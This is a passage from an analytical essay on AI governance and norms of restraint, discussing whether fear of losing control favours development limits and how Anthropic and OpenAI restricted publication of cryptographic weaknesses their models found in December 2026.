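That assumes restraint would prevent the disaster. If a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, a government that holds back may suffer the same loss and give up any chance of the gain. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Fear of losing control therefore favours a limit most strongly when both sides share the fear and can check that the other is holding back. Otherwise, each may decide it is safer for its own engineers to take the risk.

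Some evidence supports the argument. Amodei cites the OpenAI incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Anthropic's delay followed within months. According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. With torture and landmines, an attack or a war persuaded leaders that breaking a norm had become more valuable, whereas a serious AI accident could persuade them that it had become less so. So far, fear of such an accident has led to short delays, outside evaluators and calls for legislation, but the main companies are still training stronger models.

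### The cryptography restrictions of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown a more limited form of restraint. While testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the findings. They will not publish their methods, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

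The two companies also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three government agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice.

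This restraint has several features that helped older norms last. As far as anyone knows, only two companies and one government have to cooperate. "Do not publish the method" is a clear rule, and everyone would notice a published attack. The companies give up little by staying silent, because a working attack would endanger their own systems and customers. Users also have a substitute, the newer standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

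A ban on looking for such weaknesses would be much harder to maintain. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but their statement announced no pause. The companies argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory's models are searching for a flaw, and a hostile intelligence service that found one would have a strong incentive to exploit it secretly.
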